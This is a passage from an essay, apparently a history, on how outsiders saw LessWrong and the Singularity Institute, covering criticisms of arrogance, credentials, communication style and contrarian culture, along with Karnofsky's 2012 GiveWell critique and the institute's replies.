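- Nobody can actually carry out Solomonoff induction, because it is uncomputable, and the length of a program depends partly on the choice of programming language.
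- Many working physicists don't regard collapse as a real physical event in the first place, so they don't hold the view that Yudkowsky was attacking.

Many-worlds itself is a respectable position. In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, Aaronson names the physicist David Deutsch among the proponents who compare it to Copernican astronomy, a comparison which Aaronson rejects. A newcomer could easily have found physicists who shared Yudkowsky's conclusion, but would have found it much harder to find any who thought that the question was closed or that it exposed a fault in the scientific method.

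A LessWrong user later complained that the example was too controversial to teach the lesson, and found it hard to believe that physics offered no other. Another replied that any current case of scientists reaching the wrong answer would be controversial, and that only the history of science could provide a less controversial one. This seems right, and a historical example would have served newcomers better.

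The impression that LessWrong opposed science lasted well beyond these posts. In *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander answered a critic who had made this charge. He feared that if it went unanswered, people who heard he was interested in rationality would assume he was one of the "anti-intellectual crackpots who hate science" and stop listening. He thought much of the criticism was unfair, but said he often found Yudkowsky overconfident and had told him so.

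### "A diseased discipline"

Muehlhauser gave philosophers a more direct reason to take offence. *Philosophy* (2011), subtitled "A Diseased Discipline", claimed that much of the field does not even try to be clear or rigorous. He thought that analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking universities, was better but relied on intuition with little idea of how brains produce it. He complained that even the philosophers closest to his views spent too much time on "what old dead guys said" and often had no training in cognitive science or AI. He said that 95% of philosophy was no use to him, and advised anyone with a cutting-edge problem to try almost every other field first.

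The post contains more praise than its title suggests. Muehlhauser warned at the start that he was generalising broadly. He praised the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Daniel Dennett for good, new work, and said that reading contemporary atheist philosophers had led him out of fundamentalist Christianity. He also said that many important problems are fundamentally philosophical, so nobody can avoid philosophy.

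He then criticised his own side, wishing that Yudkowsky's best work were "in standard academic form" rather than scattered over hundreds of blog posts and long articles in an idiosyncratic vocabulary. His recommendations included keeping articles under 20 pages, using the field's standard terms, citing the relevant literature and avoiding language unique to LessWrong.

In *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy*, from January 2013, he guessed that 88% of physics was "crap", compared with 99% of philosophy and 99.99% of 4chan, an anonymous message board. More precisely, he claimed that almost all philosophy is useless for finding out what is true. Many scientists would agree with him, but it was odd to insult philosophers, because they were among the few academics with a professional interest in the institute's questions.

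LessWrong could also look too philosophical. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, by a former member, has a section called "Philosophy as the anti-science" that objects to the site's habit of reasoning by analogy. One such analogy was that people could no more predict a superintelligence than a chimpanzee could predict a human. The former member called this nonsense, arguing that humans can reason abstractly about anything they have enough evidence for.

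### Arguments and their authors

Yudkowsky's main reply to the demand for credentials continues the story about the geologist. Two more speakers make claims about physics. One gives a detailed argument with references, and the other makes several leaps of faith. Because the listener can now judge the arguments, the speakers' reputations matter much less. Yudkowsky wrote that someone who knows only the authority should still hear the arguments, but someone who fully knows the arguments has very little left to learn from the authority. In the language of probability, the argument "screens off" the authority.

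Horgan got a similar answer when he asked why he was wrong to call the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to settle a factual question by psychoanalysing people. Some people will be escapist whether or not a self-improving AI is possible, he argued, so finding escapists among the believers is weak evidence, and the question has to be investigated directly.

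People also had practical reasons not to rely on journals. Muehlhauser thought journals favoured established topics, so a philosopher would find it easier to publish on the definition of knowledge than on how a superintelligent machine could keep its goals through millions of changes to itself. A LessWrong user said the institute had done years of research outside academia and had begun to publish mainly to attract talent and for public relations. The user thought LessWrong was already an alternative channel for scientific publication, although "just bad at it", and directed a critic to a 2012 post, *Why Academic Papers Are A Terrible Discussion Forum*. The critic thought building a separate channel was inefficient and that anyone with publishable research should publish it.

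The reply about authority is correct, but only for a reader who fully knows the arguments. A newcomer who has not yet read them is still like the person listening to the geologist and the boy. Even reading every step may not be enough, because a lay reader can't tell which objections the author has left out. A specialist often can, which is a large part of the reason for peer review.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci is a good test because he did try to judge the argument. He works on the philosophy of science, had used Bayesian methods in his own research and was sympathetic to them. Pigliucci (2010), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*, described spending about an hour on the quantum posts. He had meant to read only *The Dilemma*, expecting a new argument that Bayesian reasoning conflicts with science, but found a defence of many-worlds that relied on two earlier posts. He read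 those too and found fictional dialogues, one of which never mentioned Bayes. When they linked to still earlier posts, he stopped, writing that "by then I had had enough".

Pigliucci then reconstructed the argument in six steps, as charitably as he could, and rejected it. He thought a theory's simplicity or beauty could not settle the matter, since choosing theories on those grounds had often led to the wrong one. And because the two accounts of quantum mechanics fit the same data, he did not see how the data could change anyone's estimate of either. Some of his readers answered that he had underrated simplicity, which scientists need whenever several theories fit the evidence. One blamed part of the confusion on Yudkowsky's habit of using "Bayes" as a name for his whole view of rationality.

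Pigliucci was hardly neutral, since he had already debated Yudkowsky and was wary of the word "singularity". But he followed the reply's advice to sceptics, with far more relevant training than most newcomers, and after an hour he still had to guess what the argument was.

A friendlier specialist, a professional philosopher who posted on LessWrong as djc, had a similar experience. djc thought it healthy for the forum to mostly ignore professional philosophy, but wanted philosophers to benefit from its good ideas. djc sent Yudkowsky's paper on decision theory, which is over a hundred pages long, to five of the world's leading decision theorists. Those who replied had clearly not grasped the main idea, and given their expertise, djc concluded that the paper was not clear enough. The way it was written had prevented the readers best able to judge the work without relying on its author's credentials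 from doing so.

### When a professor wrote the paper

The institute's defenders were right that academia had neglected the subject. In *The Singularity* (2010), a long article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, the well-known philosopher of mind David Chalmers wrote that one might expect philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers to take a great interest in an intelligence explosion, but that in practice they had not. I. J. Good's 1965 article received little attention at the time, even though he was an eminent academic. Most of the later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops that the Singularity Institute organised.

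Chalmers suggested that the idea's highly speculative flavour had perhaps caused the resistance. He thought this was a shame, because the argument deserved to be taken seriously. He also listed exceptions, including work by Bostrom and Robin Hanson, and symposia that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised at Indiana in 1999 and Stanford in 2000. If Chalmers is right, a degree would not have removed the main obstacle for Yudkowsky, since Good's credentials had not removed it either.

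Chalmers's own article presented the argument differently, as numbered premises: before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as people; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any person; and soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He added that a disaster or a deliberate decision could interrupt the sequence. He explained that this layout let opponents see exactly what they had to deny. He defined "before long" as within centuries, and put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

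Many academics responded to Chalmers's article. In a later article, he thanked the contributors of 26 commentaries, and the journal devoted a special issue to the subject in 2012. The philosopher David Thorstad's survey of the literature since then lists that issue and several volumes of essays. The Australian National University's page for Chalmers's article records 427 citations.

It is hard to say how much of the response was due to Chalmers's reputation and how much to his writing, because his article differed from the institute's texts in both. The response also fits Yudkowsky's view that only exceptional standing makes people listen. But the commentators could reply without being convinced. Yudkowsky had argued that credentials would not make people believe him, whereas the commenters who asked for papers mostly wanted a reason to consider the institute's arguments.

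The institute deserves some credit for the article, since Chalmers wrote that an invitation to its 2009 Singularity Summit had spurred him to think further about the subject. His experience also supports the complaint that journals are slow. His critics' replies came out two years after the article, when most readers would have forgotten a LessWrong thread of the same age.

### What machine-learning researchers liked in 2022

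In a small pilot study in 2022, two researchers asked randomly chosen authors from three leading machine-learning conferences to read or watch eight short introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

A series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had the highest combined rating. Next, with similar ratings, were a talk about what AI researchers think of the risks from AI and an essay by Sam Bowman, who works on language models. Work by John Schulman, a researcher at OpenAI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, came after those. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard was rated lower, and a talk on existential risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith came last. People who already cared about AI safety tended to think highly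 of both Cotra's essay and Carlsmith's talk.

The participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Critics had told the institute roughly the same thing ten years earlier. Academic standing was evidently not all that mattered to the participants, since Russell ranked lower than his standing would predict.

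The ranking can't show that presentation made the difference, because the texts also made different claims. One commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and never explicitly say that AI could destroy humanity, so there was less in them to dislike. The same people rated all eight items in a fixed order, which may have affected the scores, and one of the organisers had given the talk that did so well. The study measured how much people agreed with each text, but not whether it had changed their minds. The same commenter guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, but would come away from the talk knowing that alignment was a real field of research.

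## Claims of exceptional ability and importance

Outsiders were much more likely to come across what Yudkowsky and his colleagues said about their own abilities than to look up his degree or the institute's papers, because these claims appeared in the same blog posts and videos that introduced people to the subject. By 2010, some of the people who most wanted the cause to succeed thought the claims were driving others away from it.

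### How one remark could harm a cause

The fullest explanation of how this could happen is in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), by a graduate student in pure mathematics who posted on LessWrong as multifoliaterose. The author wanted more people to think seriously about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, but thought that talking about it could easily have the opposite effect:

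1. A listener hears the speaker make a claim that seems incredible.
2. The listener thinks less of the speaker and becomes less willing to believe the speaker's other claims.
3. If the listener knows that the speaker campaigns against existential risk, the listener thinks less of that cause too.
4. Other people, who may never have heard the original claim, keep away from the cause so that nobody associates them with it.

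The idea that a bad impression spreads in this way came from Yvain, another LessWrong writer, who had compared the brain to the forum's karma system. In Yvain's example, a person who is allergic to cats gives "cats" a couple of downvotes. A listener who can't check a claim will react to it the same way whether or not it is true.

According to multifoliaterose, people react worst when the speaker seems to want status or a feeling of importance. Yvain had given a similar explanation for belief in conspiracy theories. Most people think less of the believer, but the believer gets to feel like one of the few who know an important secret. A man who says that the world is in danger and that he is one of the few who can save it may look much like that believer to a stranger.

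The post's main example came from a video Q&A Yudkowsky gave in January 2010. He said that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". A colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would have the job of recognizing "another Eliezer Yudkowsky" if one showed up who could take over the project, and Yudkowsky didn't know of anyone else who could do that. Read closely, this is mostly a succession plan, which any small organization should have. But multifoliaterose thought people could easily hear it as a claim that Yudkowsky's work was worth more to humanity than almost anyone else's. Listeners had no way to verify that, even if it was true.

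The author had met many clever people in graduate school who, the author thought, should have taken existential risk more seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible, and the author believed that hearing of him had made them less inclined to think about the subject. This evidence is useful because it concerns outsiders who would probably never have complained on LessWrong themselves. But it is second-hand, includes no numbers, and relies on the author's impression of why they reacted as they did. Some may simply have disagreed with the argument.

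A newcomer who commented on the post thought its main point was "if anything, an understatement". This person was open to contrarian views and not much impressed by academic respectability, so should have been easy to win over. The newcomer already took the risks from technology more seriously after reading Yudkowsky and others, but kept seeing "red flags" on the site and thought they must be alienating huge numbers of good potential readers. The worst was the recent departure of a user called Roko after a quarrel, which had little to do with boasting. The newcomer didn't fully agree with any of the post's specific complaints, but mainly thought that prominent members seemed oblivious to how outsiders would take what they wrote.

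### Whether the losses outweighed the gains

The author went further and concluded that giving money to the institute probably did net harm, arguing that its staff were making claims people found incredible and were "poisoning" the idea of reducing existential risk for everyone else who might have worked on it. By the author's account, Carl Shulman accepted that the institute had done some damage of this kind but thought its overall effect on interest in the subject was positive.

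Vassar took a third view, as far as the author could tell from their correspondence. He apparently thought anyone who lost interest in existential risk because of a remark like Yudkowsky's was too irrational to be of much use anyway. The author found this unconvincing, but warned of a possible misunderstanding and invited Vassar to state his position publicly.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the three views differ. In this example, some people start helping because of the institute, and others who would have helped are put off.

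| View | People gained | People lost | Value of each person lost, compared with each gained | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multifoliaterose | 10 | 25 | Equal | −15 |
| Carl Shulman | 25 | 10 | Equal | +15 |
| Vassar, as multifoliaterose understood him | 10 | 25 | One tenth | +7.5 |

Shulman and multifoliaterose agreed that the institute was both gaining and losing people, but disagreed about which group was larger. Nobody had counted either group. Vassar reportedly thought the people lost were of almost no value to the institute, in which case the count would hardly matter. Some regulars made the same filtering argument for the required reading. It fits this case badly, because the people lost included mathematicians, whom the institute particularly wanted to recruit, and because it is not obviously irrational to distrust a claim one can't check.

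The author advised withholding donations and telling the institute that the money would arrive once its staff were more careful about what they said. The author thought this was the better strategy even if Shulman was right.

One reader questioned this advice because Yudkowsky was asking people for money, and somebody would eventually ask him whether the institute's work was more valuable than everyone else's. He could hardly reply that he lacked the evidence to convince a typical smart person. The author answered that organizations normally reveal some things only when asked, and that Yudkowsky didn't need to make such a large claim, since a charity can be the best place for the next donation without doing the most valuable work in the world. The author thought that some politicians mattered more to humanity than all existential risk researchers put together, but that this didn't mean they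 needed the money more.

Another commenter thought that part of the offence came from an unusual moral standard. If the survival of all future generations matters far more than present suffering, people who work to prevent extinction automatically rank among the most important. Most people don't measure value this way, and may feel attacked when someone ranks their work by a standard they never accepted. The commenter compared this reaction to the anger that vegetarians provoke.

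### The critic's second thoughts

In October 2010 multifoliaterose published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, which listed eight mistakes in that post and the three that followed it. The series had begun during the Singularity Summit, when the institute's staff were too busy to respond. It contained too little praise, and one of the later posts criticized Yudkowsky personally, which made many readers uncomfortable. Mentioning charities that worked in poor countries had also given some readers the impression that the author cared little about existential risk.

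The author's most serious mistake was not showing the drafts to a supporter of the institute first. In long conversations afterwards, Carl Shulman corrected what the author called "crucial misconceptions". The institute had been doing valuable things the author hadn't known about, and some of its policies were better than they had looked.

The author reported losing credibility because of these mistakes, and said that some of the people the posts were meant to influence had stopped taking them seriously. Several readers had decided that the author had an agenda against the institute. The posts had thus provoked much the same reaction that the first post described, but this time the target was a critic, and the people reacting prided themselves on judging arguments on their merits.

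In February 2014 the author added a note to *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, saying that the post had relied on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute. The author still considered the concerns legitimate, but wrote that they had mattered less than the post suggested and no longer applied to the organization. This removes most of the support for the claim that donations did net harm. But the author did not withdraw the account of how a bad impression spreads, or the report about the mathematicians.

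### The director asks for examples

By January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, was worried about the same problem. He had written a post arguing that rationality could greatly help people in life, using examples from his own because he could share them in detail. In *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem*, he wrote that some readers seemed to have heard "I'm super-awesome. Don't you wish you were more like me?" He thought this was part of a larger pattern and asked LessWrong users for the worst examples. He also asked where the institute was too arrogant, where it wasn't arrogant enough, and what it should do.

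He quoted a friend who said that Caltech undergraduates and academic mathematicians have a taboo against advertising their own achievements. They gain status passively, by doing good work, and must appear not to care about it. Muehlhauser had boasted that everyone at the institute's discussions "knows and applies an insane amount of all the major sciences". The friend said any Caltech undergraduate would roll their eyes at this, because Muehlhauser seemed to be comparing his colleagues with the general public rather than with scientists.

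The friend had taken Yudkowsky's arrogance as a sign of "technical cluelessness", and gave this as one reason for not donating until after meeting someone from the institute in person. This is better evidence than the report about the graduate students, because the friend was describing their own decision. The friend did eventually donate, but most readers of the website would never meet anyone from the institute.

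Most of the answers in the thread were about boasts without results. One commenter found the institute's claims about its rationality self-congratulatory and "lame", and pointed out that it had apparently failed to get even one of 200 volunteers to share some links. Muehlhauser admitted that the institute was not yet good at many things, but said that Yudkowsky was an easy candidate for having awesome powers. He said Yudkowsky had written both the Sequences and the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction ever, as well as an early book on Friendly AI that was far ahead of its time.

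In reply, the commenter described how the list might look to an ordinary person. Yudkowsky had written something 11 years earlier that the institute itself now considered out of date, a series of esoteric blog posts that some people liked, and a new version of Harry Potter with no obvious connection to saving the world. Another user had found the novel very useful in conversation, because friends who had enjoyed it were happy to hear what else its author did.

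Other commenters objected to the tone. One thought Yudkowsky was sometimes "too preachy" and suggested that the institute communicate more carefully, like Karnofsky or Carl Shulman. Another remembered being annoyed by the arrogance only once, when a LessWrong page on free will said that the site had "fully and completely dissolved" the question and that aspiring readers should try to solve it for themselves. The commenter thought this sounded like a taunt combined with an entrance test.

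Some people thought the pride was deserved. One said Yudkowsky had answered most of the big questions in philosophy, either by solving them or by brilliantly summarizing other people's solutions, and was entitled to feel smug. This commenter advised Muehlhauser to be humbler and leave the arrogant-sounding statements to Yudkowsky, whose reputation for arrogance could hardly get worse. Another reader found arrogance refreshing and guessed that many LessWrong users felt the same. If so, the forum's regulars were poor judges of how the institute sounded to outsiders.

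multifoliaterose joined the discussion too, and agreed with the commenters who described academic customs. The author now realized that academics are unusually strict about modesty, and that the 2010 criticism had been off the mark to that extent. The mathematicians' reaction may therefore say less about how programmers, business people or students in other subjects would have reacted.

### A boast nobody could find

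Muehlhauser's friend had also mentioned Yudkowsky's "claim of world-class mathematical ability". Someone at the institute asked around, and nobody could remember him making it. They did remember him wishing he were better at mathematics, and the institute had considered hiring him an advanced tutor. Another commenter put Yudkowsky's knowledge at about the level of a third- or fourth-year mathematics student and said he had never claimed otherwise. Yudkowsky challenged readers to find anywhere he had called himself a mathematical genius, and nobody who replied in the thread cited one. One user called this a "Chuck Norris problem", after the actor who is the subject of many jokes about impossible feats.

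Yudkowsky suspected that critics had made up much of the institute's supposed arrogance. He thought they reacted first and found reasons later, as with his lack of a PhD, and that some of them instinctively objected when anyone attempted something above their own social status. Some readers had found the young hero of his Harry Potter novel unbearable in much the same way, and he wanted one explanation for both reactions. One user replied that acting above one's station is a pretty good working definition of arrogance, and that Yudkowsky couldn't do his job without it.

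But other examples were easy to trace. A commenter complained that the institute had called itself the charity with the highest expected return, which was bound to sound self-serving from the people who would receive the money. Muehlhauser thought he had heard this claim too but couldn't find it until someone pointed him to one of Yudkowsky's video answers. XiXiDu collected passages from Yudkowsky's posts, including one about the only time he tried a mainstream AI conference. Yudkowsky wrote that he had found the ordinary researchers "way below the level of the big names" and left early, wondering what he was doing there.

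Muehlhauser said these were good examples of why people thought the institute was arrogant, and asked whether any of the statements were false. XiXiDu answered that some probably were, but that this was irrelevant to a discussion of public relations. Several others agreed. A complaint about arrogance can be about whether the claims are true, as Muehlhauser asked, or about how they sound to outsiders, which concerned the others.

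### Sounding arrogant and being overconfident

People are overconfident if they are surer of something than their evidence justifies. Someone who makes a hundred predictions and is 90% sure of each is overconfident if only sixty come true, but not if ninety do, however modest or arrogant they sound. Whether they sound arrogant depends on the listeners and their customs. In the 2010 discussion, a programmer mentioned that non-technical colleagues disliked hearing "maybe" and "probably" so often, although "it'll probably work" accurately described how often the code worked.

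Vladimir Nesov, a regular LessWrong user, objected that people can't choose how confident to be, and that appearing less confident than they are amounts to lying. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, multifoliaterose replied that writers can honestly sound less certain by giving their reasons before their conclusion, without changing what they say. This order also gives readers a chance to follow the reasoning before they dismiss the writer as mad.

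A writer can also sound arrogant by leaving no room for objections. One commenter on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* said that a certain way of writing is arrogant because it implies that the writer has "already thought of and rejected" anything the reader could say. Another thought that the argument for dangerous AI "should be unrefutable" for anyone who already believed in a very fast intelligence explosion. A newcomer who didn't believe in one would have noticed that this was a large assumption.

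The meteorite remark sounded arrogant to some people, but it is harder to say whether it was overconfident. In one of the later posts in the 2010 series, multifoliaterose argued that nobody can have good reason to believe they are the most important person in history unless they have already visibly changed humanity's fate. Yudkowsky replied, much as he had to Horgan, that people should examine the premises directly, such as how dangerous AI is and who is working on it. One reader added that if Yudkowsky's death did doom the world, it would be because nobody else had tried to solve the problem, not because nobody else could. The institute had only a handful of employees at the time, so it was not much of a boast to say that one of them would be hard to replace. The claim that their work might save the world was much larger.

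Critics could be overconfident too. In a comment, multifoliaterose put the chance that Yudkowsky would succeed in playing a critical role in his Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion. A reader replied with a rough calculation that gave at least one in 10,000. The reader pointed out that the lower figure is very hard to maintain for anyone who gives the higher one even a little credence. If there is a 90% chance that one in a billion is right and a 10% chance that one in 10,000 is right, the overall probability is:

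0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00001

This is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the original estimate. In his October post, multifoliaterose said that the figure referred only to an attempt by a dozen people or fewer to build a Friendly AI by themselves, and he conceded that the comment should have said so.

None of this shows that the institute's own confidence was justified. One commenter in the 2012 thread summarized several of the passages XiXiDu had collected as a claim that Yudkowsky understood AI much better than the overwhelming majority of professional researchers. This was unlikely from the start, because the field was large and included companies like Google and IBM. The commenter wanted to see achievements significantly greater than theirs before believing it.

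Another commenter said that a group that had invented its cause to raise money would hide its finances, avoid prominent people, charge a lot for classes and censor dissent. The commenter thought the institute did none of these. A critic replied that this test would catch frauds but not people who were deceiving themselves. Such people would be sincere and open, and would see greatness in any of their work that was hard to evaluate, but would have no indisputable achievements. This described the worry more fairly, and Karnofsky made a similar case in much more detail a few months later.

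### Karnofsky's reasons for distrust

GiveWell's supporters had repeatedly asked it to evaluate the institute. In May 2012, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend donating. Part of his critique was about AI itself. For example, he thought developers could make an advanced AI much safer by building it as a tool that only offers information, like a program that suggests driving routes, and that the institute had ignored this possibility. The rest was about whether the organization deserved trust.

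In his 2011 interview with the staff, he had deferred to people who knew more about AI. Since then he had read a very large share of the institute's publications and talked at length with its supporters, but he still had not found a clear answer to his main objections. Because one of the institute's major goals was to make people aware of the danger, he took the lack of clear, concise arguments as evidence about its general competence.

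He also thought that such important claims, if well argued, should have attracted more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He couldn't find a public statement in which either man endorsed the institute's specific views, and after watching them speak at Singularity Summits, he suspected that they disagreed with those views.

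Karnofsky's third concern was that the institute seldom put itself in a position to find out it was wrong. A company learns from its sales whether its product is any good, but a charity trying to prevent a disaster decades away gets no such feedback. He suggested the staff test themselves on something with a clear result, such as an invention they could sell. The institute's stated goals, like "publish more papers", were too vague for anyone to tell whether it had failed.

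His fourth point was that the institute and its supporters often implied, without strong evidence, that they were more rational than other people or understood rationality better. The institute was also setting up a separate group to train the public in rationality. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little in them. But he compared them to enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player, which would not show that the writer could play. He quoted Yudkowsky's own warning against defining a rationalist as anyone other than the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". He thought successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations or wealth would be better evidence, and that the staff did not stand out on any of these.

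Karnofsky thought this belief was already doing damage. When people rejected the institute's arguments, it often seemed to conclude that they were less rational instead of trying to improve the arguments. Vassar's view of people put off by Yudkowsky's remarks is an example, if multifoliaterose understood it correctly. An organization that thinks like this learns nothing from the people it loses, because it takes their leaving as a sign that they weren't worth keeping. Karnofsky also feared that the institute would hire and listen to only people who already agreed with it.

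In 2009, thieves took $118,803 from the institute, which had a budget of $541,080 that year. Karnofsky thought that losing more than a fifth of the budget pointed to a major failure in hiring or financial controls, and he had not seen a satisfactory public explanation.

Karnofsky also praised the staff for sincerely wanting to help the world and for caring more about being right than about being conventional or polite. He had a good impression of the new leadership and expected some improvement. Still, he thought withholding money would probably help the institute's mission more than donating. This was close to the advice multifoliaterose had given in 2010. Karnofsky later changed his mind about several of these questions.

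### The institute's reply

Muehlhauser replied in the comments with a long list of reforms since September 2011. The institute now had a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, a working donor database and several people checking its bank accounts. He said the list showed only that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". When he first phoned the institute's advisers as director, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate.

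Yudkowsky argued that these improvements could not have happened without the earlier donations. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, writing that many of the reforms had cost very little and came straight from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit. He wrote that the obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality". Yudkowsky later clarified that he had known he could not run the organization, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. He said the donations had allowed it to survive until it found someone who could.

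This frankness impressed some readers, one of whom wrote "I just fell in love with SI." Others thought less of the institute. One commenter asked how likely it was that the staff, if they had ignored basic, well-understood advice on running a charity, had also missed something basic when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. The question was reasonable, although bookkeeping is weak evidence about someone's grasp of AI. A commenter who knew several other charities said that taking years to become competent was normal, but the institute had led people to expect better than that.

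In July 2012 Muehlhauser answered point by point in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He again conceded that the institute's arguments were often unclear, and said that it lacked impressive endorsements partly because it hadn't tried very hard to get them. He pointed out that the leading AI textbook now discussed Friendly AI and the work of people associated with the institute. He still thought that its staff were generally more rational than most people, but admitted that they had often overestimated their own rationality, "myself included". He had told colleagues that one reason to help start the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate training group, was that they needed to become more rational themselves.

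But he rejected worldly success as a test. He wrote that psychologists who study rationality find that it predicts success only weakly, at least at the levels people can currently reach through training, and that inheriting a billion dollars or being born with an excellent work ethic would be a more reliable route. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that rational people must be rich, but it doesn't address Karnofsky's main point, that he had seen no good evidence of exceptional rationality of any kind. It also makes the institute's claim less attractive, because when a skill has so little effect on results, outsiders can't easily detect it and people can easily imagine they have it.

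Muehlhauser argued that donors should fund the reforms rather than wait for them. The institute already had supporters, money and experience, so improving it would be easier than starting again. He conceded that it also had "some bad reputation", which a new organization would not have.

Another user reposted Karnofsky's section on trust as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, so that people could discuss it separately. One regular thought it had probably persuaded nobody, because LessWrong users had long been making the same points among themselves. Another reader, who came to the site mostly for its cognitive science and philosophy, immediately disagreed. This reader had no firm opinion of the institute and had often heard on the site that donating to it was a good idea, but found Karnofsky's argument very persuasive.

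## Contrarian habits, harsh debate and moderation

When Muehlhauser asked LessWrong users for examples of his institute's arrogance, they gave him many. Such criticism was normal on the forum. Members disagreed openly, downvoted weak comments and seldom voiced praise. They also thought an unpopular conclusion might be a sign of good reasoning. Newcomers could easily find these habits hostile or cranky, though regulars valued them as honesty.

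### A culture of objections

Yudkowsky himself thought the habit of objecting had gone too far. In *Why Our Kind Can’t Cooperate* (2009), he described a fundraising appeal he had run for an unnamed nonprofit, which a later edition identifies as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He sent it to several mailing lists read largely by atheists, libertarians, programmers and science fiction fans. Almost at once, people began posting their reasons for not donating. Some questioned the mission, and others suggested better sources of money but didn't offer to approach them. Donations were arriving too, some with warm notes, but no donor mentioned this on the lists, so as far as each of them knew, nobody else had given anything.

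Yudkowsky compared this with the synagogue of his childhood, where members called out their pledges from their seats. He also asked readers to imagine a conference audience that finds it normal when the first person at the microphone objects to a graph and the second disputes a claim, but is horrified if both just say that the talk was brilliant and sit down. He called this a "culture of objections". He thought people in these circles used clever objections to show their intelligence, and that a group which tolerates only disagreement hears only some of its members' honest thoughts.

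Someone new to such a group will underestimate how much its members agree, and may think the group disliked a post that most members enjoyed. Upvotes on LessWrong supplied some of the missing approval, but without the paragraph of reasons that often came with an objection.

Yudkowsky worried less about harshness towards weak comments. In another 2009 post, he addressed readers who wanted to downvote a comment but feared they merely disliked its author or conclusion. He bet that such comments really were bad at least nine times out of ten.

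In March 2011, a user proposed in *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?* that members stop downvoting people who had not yet read the Sequences. The user also listed things that might make an outsider think LessWrong was a cult, including social pressure from the karma system. One member replied that they voted on merit and obnoxiousness, regardless of what a person had read. The user answered that newcomers had no way of knowing this. Another member thought voters were already far too lenient, and suggested starting every post with a slightly negative score and lowering it further the more its writer had posted.

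### The price of joining

In *Your Price for Joining* (March 2009), Yudkowsky argued that people like his readers were too reluctant to join groups. He illustrated this with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Most people refuse an offer below 20%, which works well enough with two players. But if 50 people each insisted on 20%, they would be demanding ten times the money available. Yudkowsky thought nonconformists often made similar demands of shared projects, withholding their help until a project did things their way. He was tired of reading the "451st public email" from someone who wouldn't contribute until the website changed its font. He held that a fault is no reason to stay away from a good cause if it is not worth fixing oneself and nobody is acting in bad faith.

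This argument was aimed at people who already supported a cause but held back over details, and it is less convincing for a newcomer. One commenter pointed out that anyone who stays out of a group keeps an independent reputation, while others can mock a member for anything the group does. Another thought it felt dangerous to join a group one didn't fully support, because groups often drift or get hijacked. Joining can therefore carry risks beyond the time and effort involved, and a reader has good reason to look at a group's other opinions first.

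### Beliefs that came as a package

Visitors to LessWrong soon came across several of these other opinions. Yudkowsky defended the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, many posts assumed that God does not exist, and some users had signed up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The argument that AI could be dangerous does not depend on any of these views.

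Yudkowsky thought such a combination could be informative. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, from December 2009, he guessed that people who hold one unpopular view are more likely to hold others. Some have studied each question carefully and others just enjoy being contrary, so the difficulty is telling them apart. He proposed a method:

1. Choose a few disputed questions whose answers are certain.
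2. Poll a large number of educated people on these questions and many others.
3. Find the people who answer the certain questions correctly.
4. See what else they believe more often than other contrarians do.

If this group took cold fusion seriously, for example, Yudkowsky would look into it more closely. He chose three "slam-dunks" for the first step: atheism, many-worlds, and the impossibility of "p-zombies", imaginary beings physically identical to people but not conscious. He left out cryonics because it also depends on values and guesses about society. He admitted that his three questions had more in common with each other than with a subject like nutrition, and that a longer list would be more likely to contain a mistake.

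One reader asked how many-worlds could be a slam-dunk for someone who couldn't follow the mathematics of quantum physics, when people who could follow it disagreed. The reply was that the answers had to be certain in reality, and that respondents could reach them however they liked, including by choosing the right physicists to trust. That reply doesn't help a reader judge whether the list itself is right. Another commenter warned that publishing the list would encourage "rationalist posers" to adopt its answers as a badge.

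A visitor could use the same method on LessWrong with a different list. Someone who was confident that the many-worlds question was still open would see its place among the slam-dunks as a sign of bad judgment, and so would trust the forum less on AI. This inference is reasonable if the same people reached both conclusions by the same style of reasoning, but much weaker if the arguments have little in common, as with quantum mechanics and the goals of a self-improving program.

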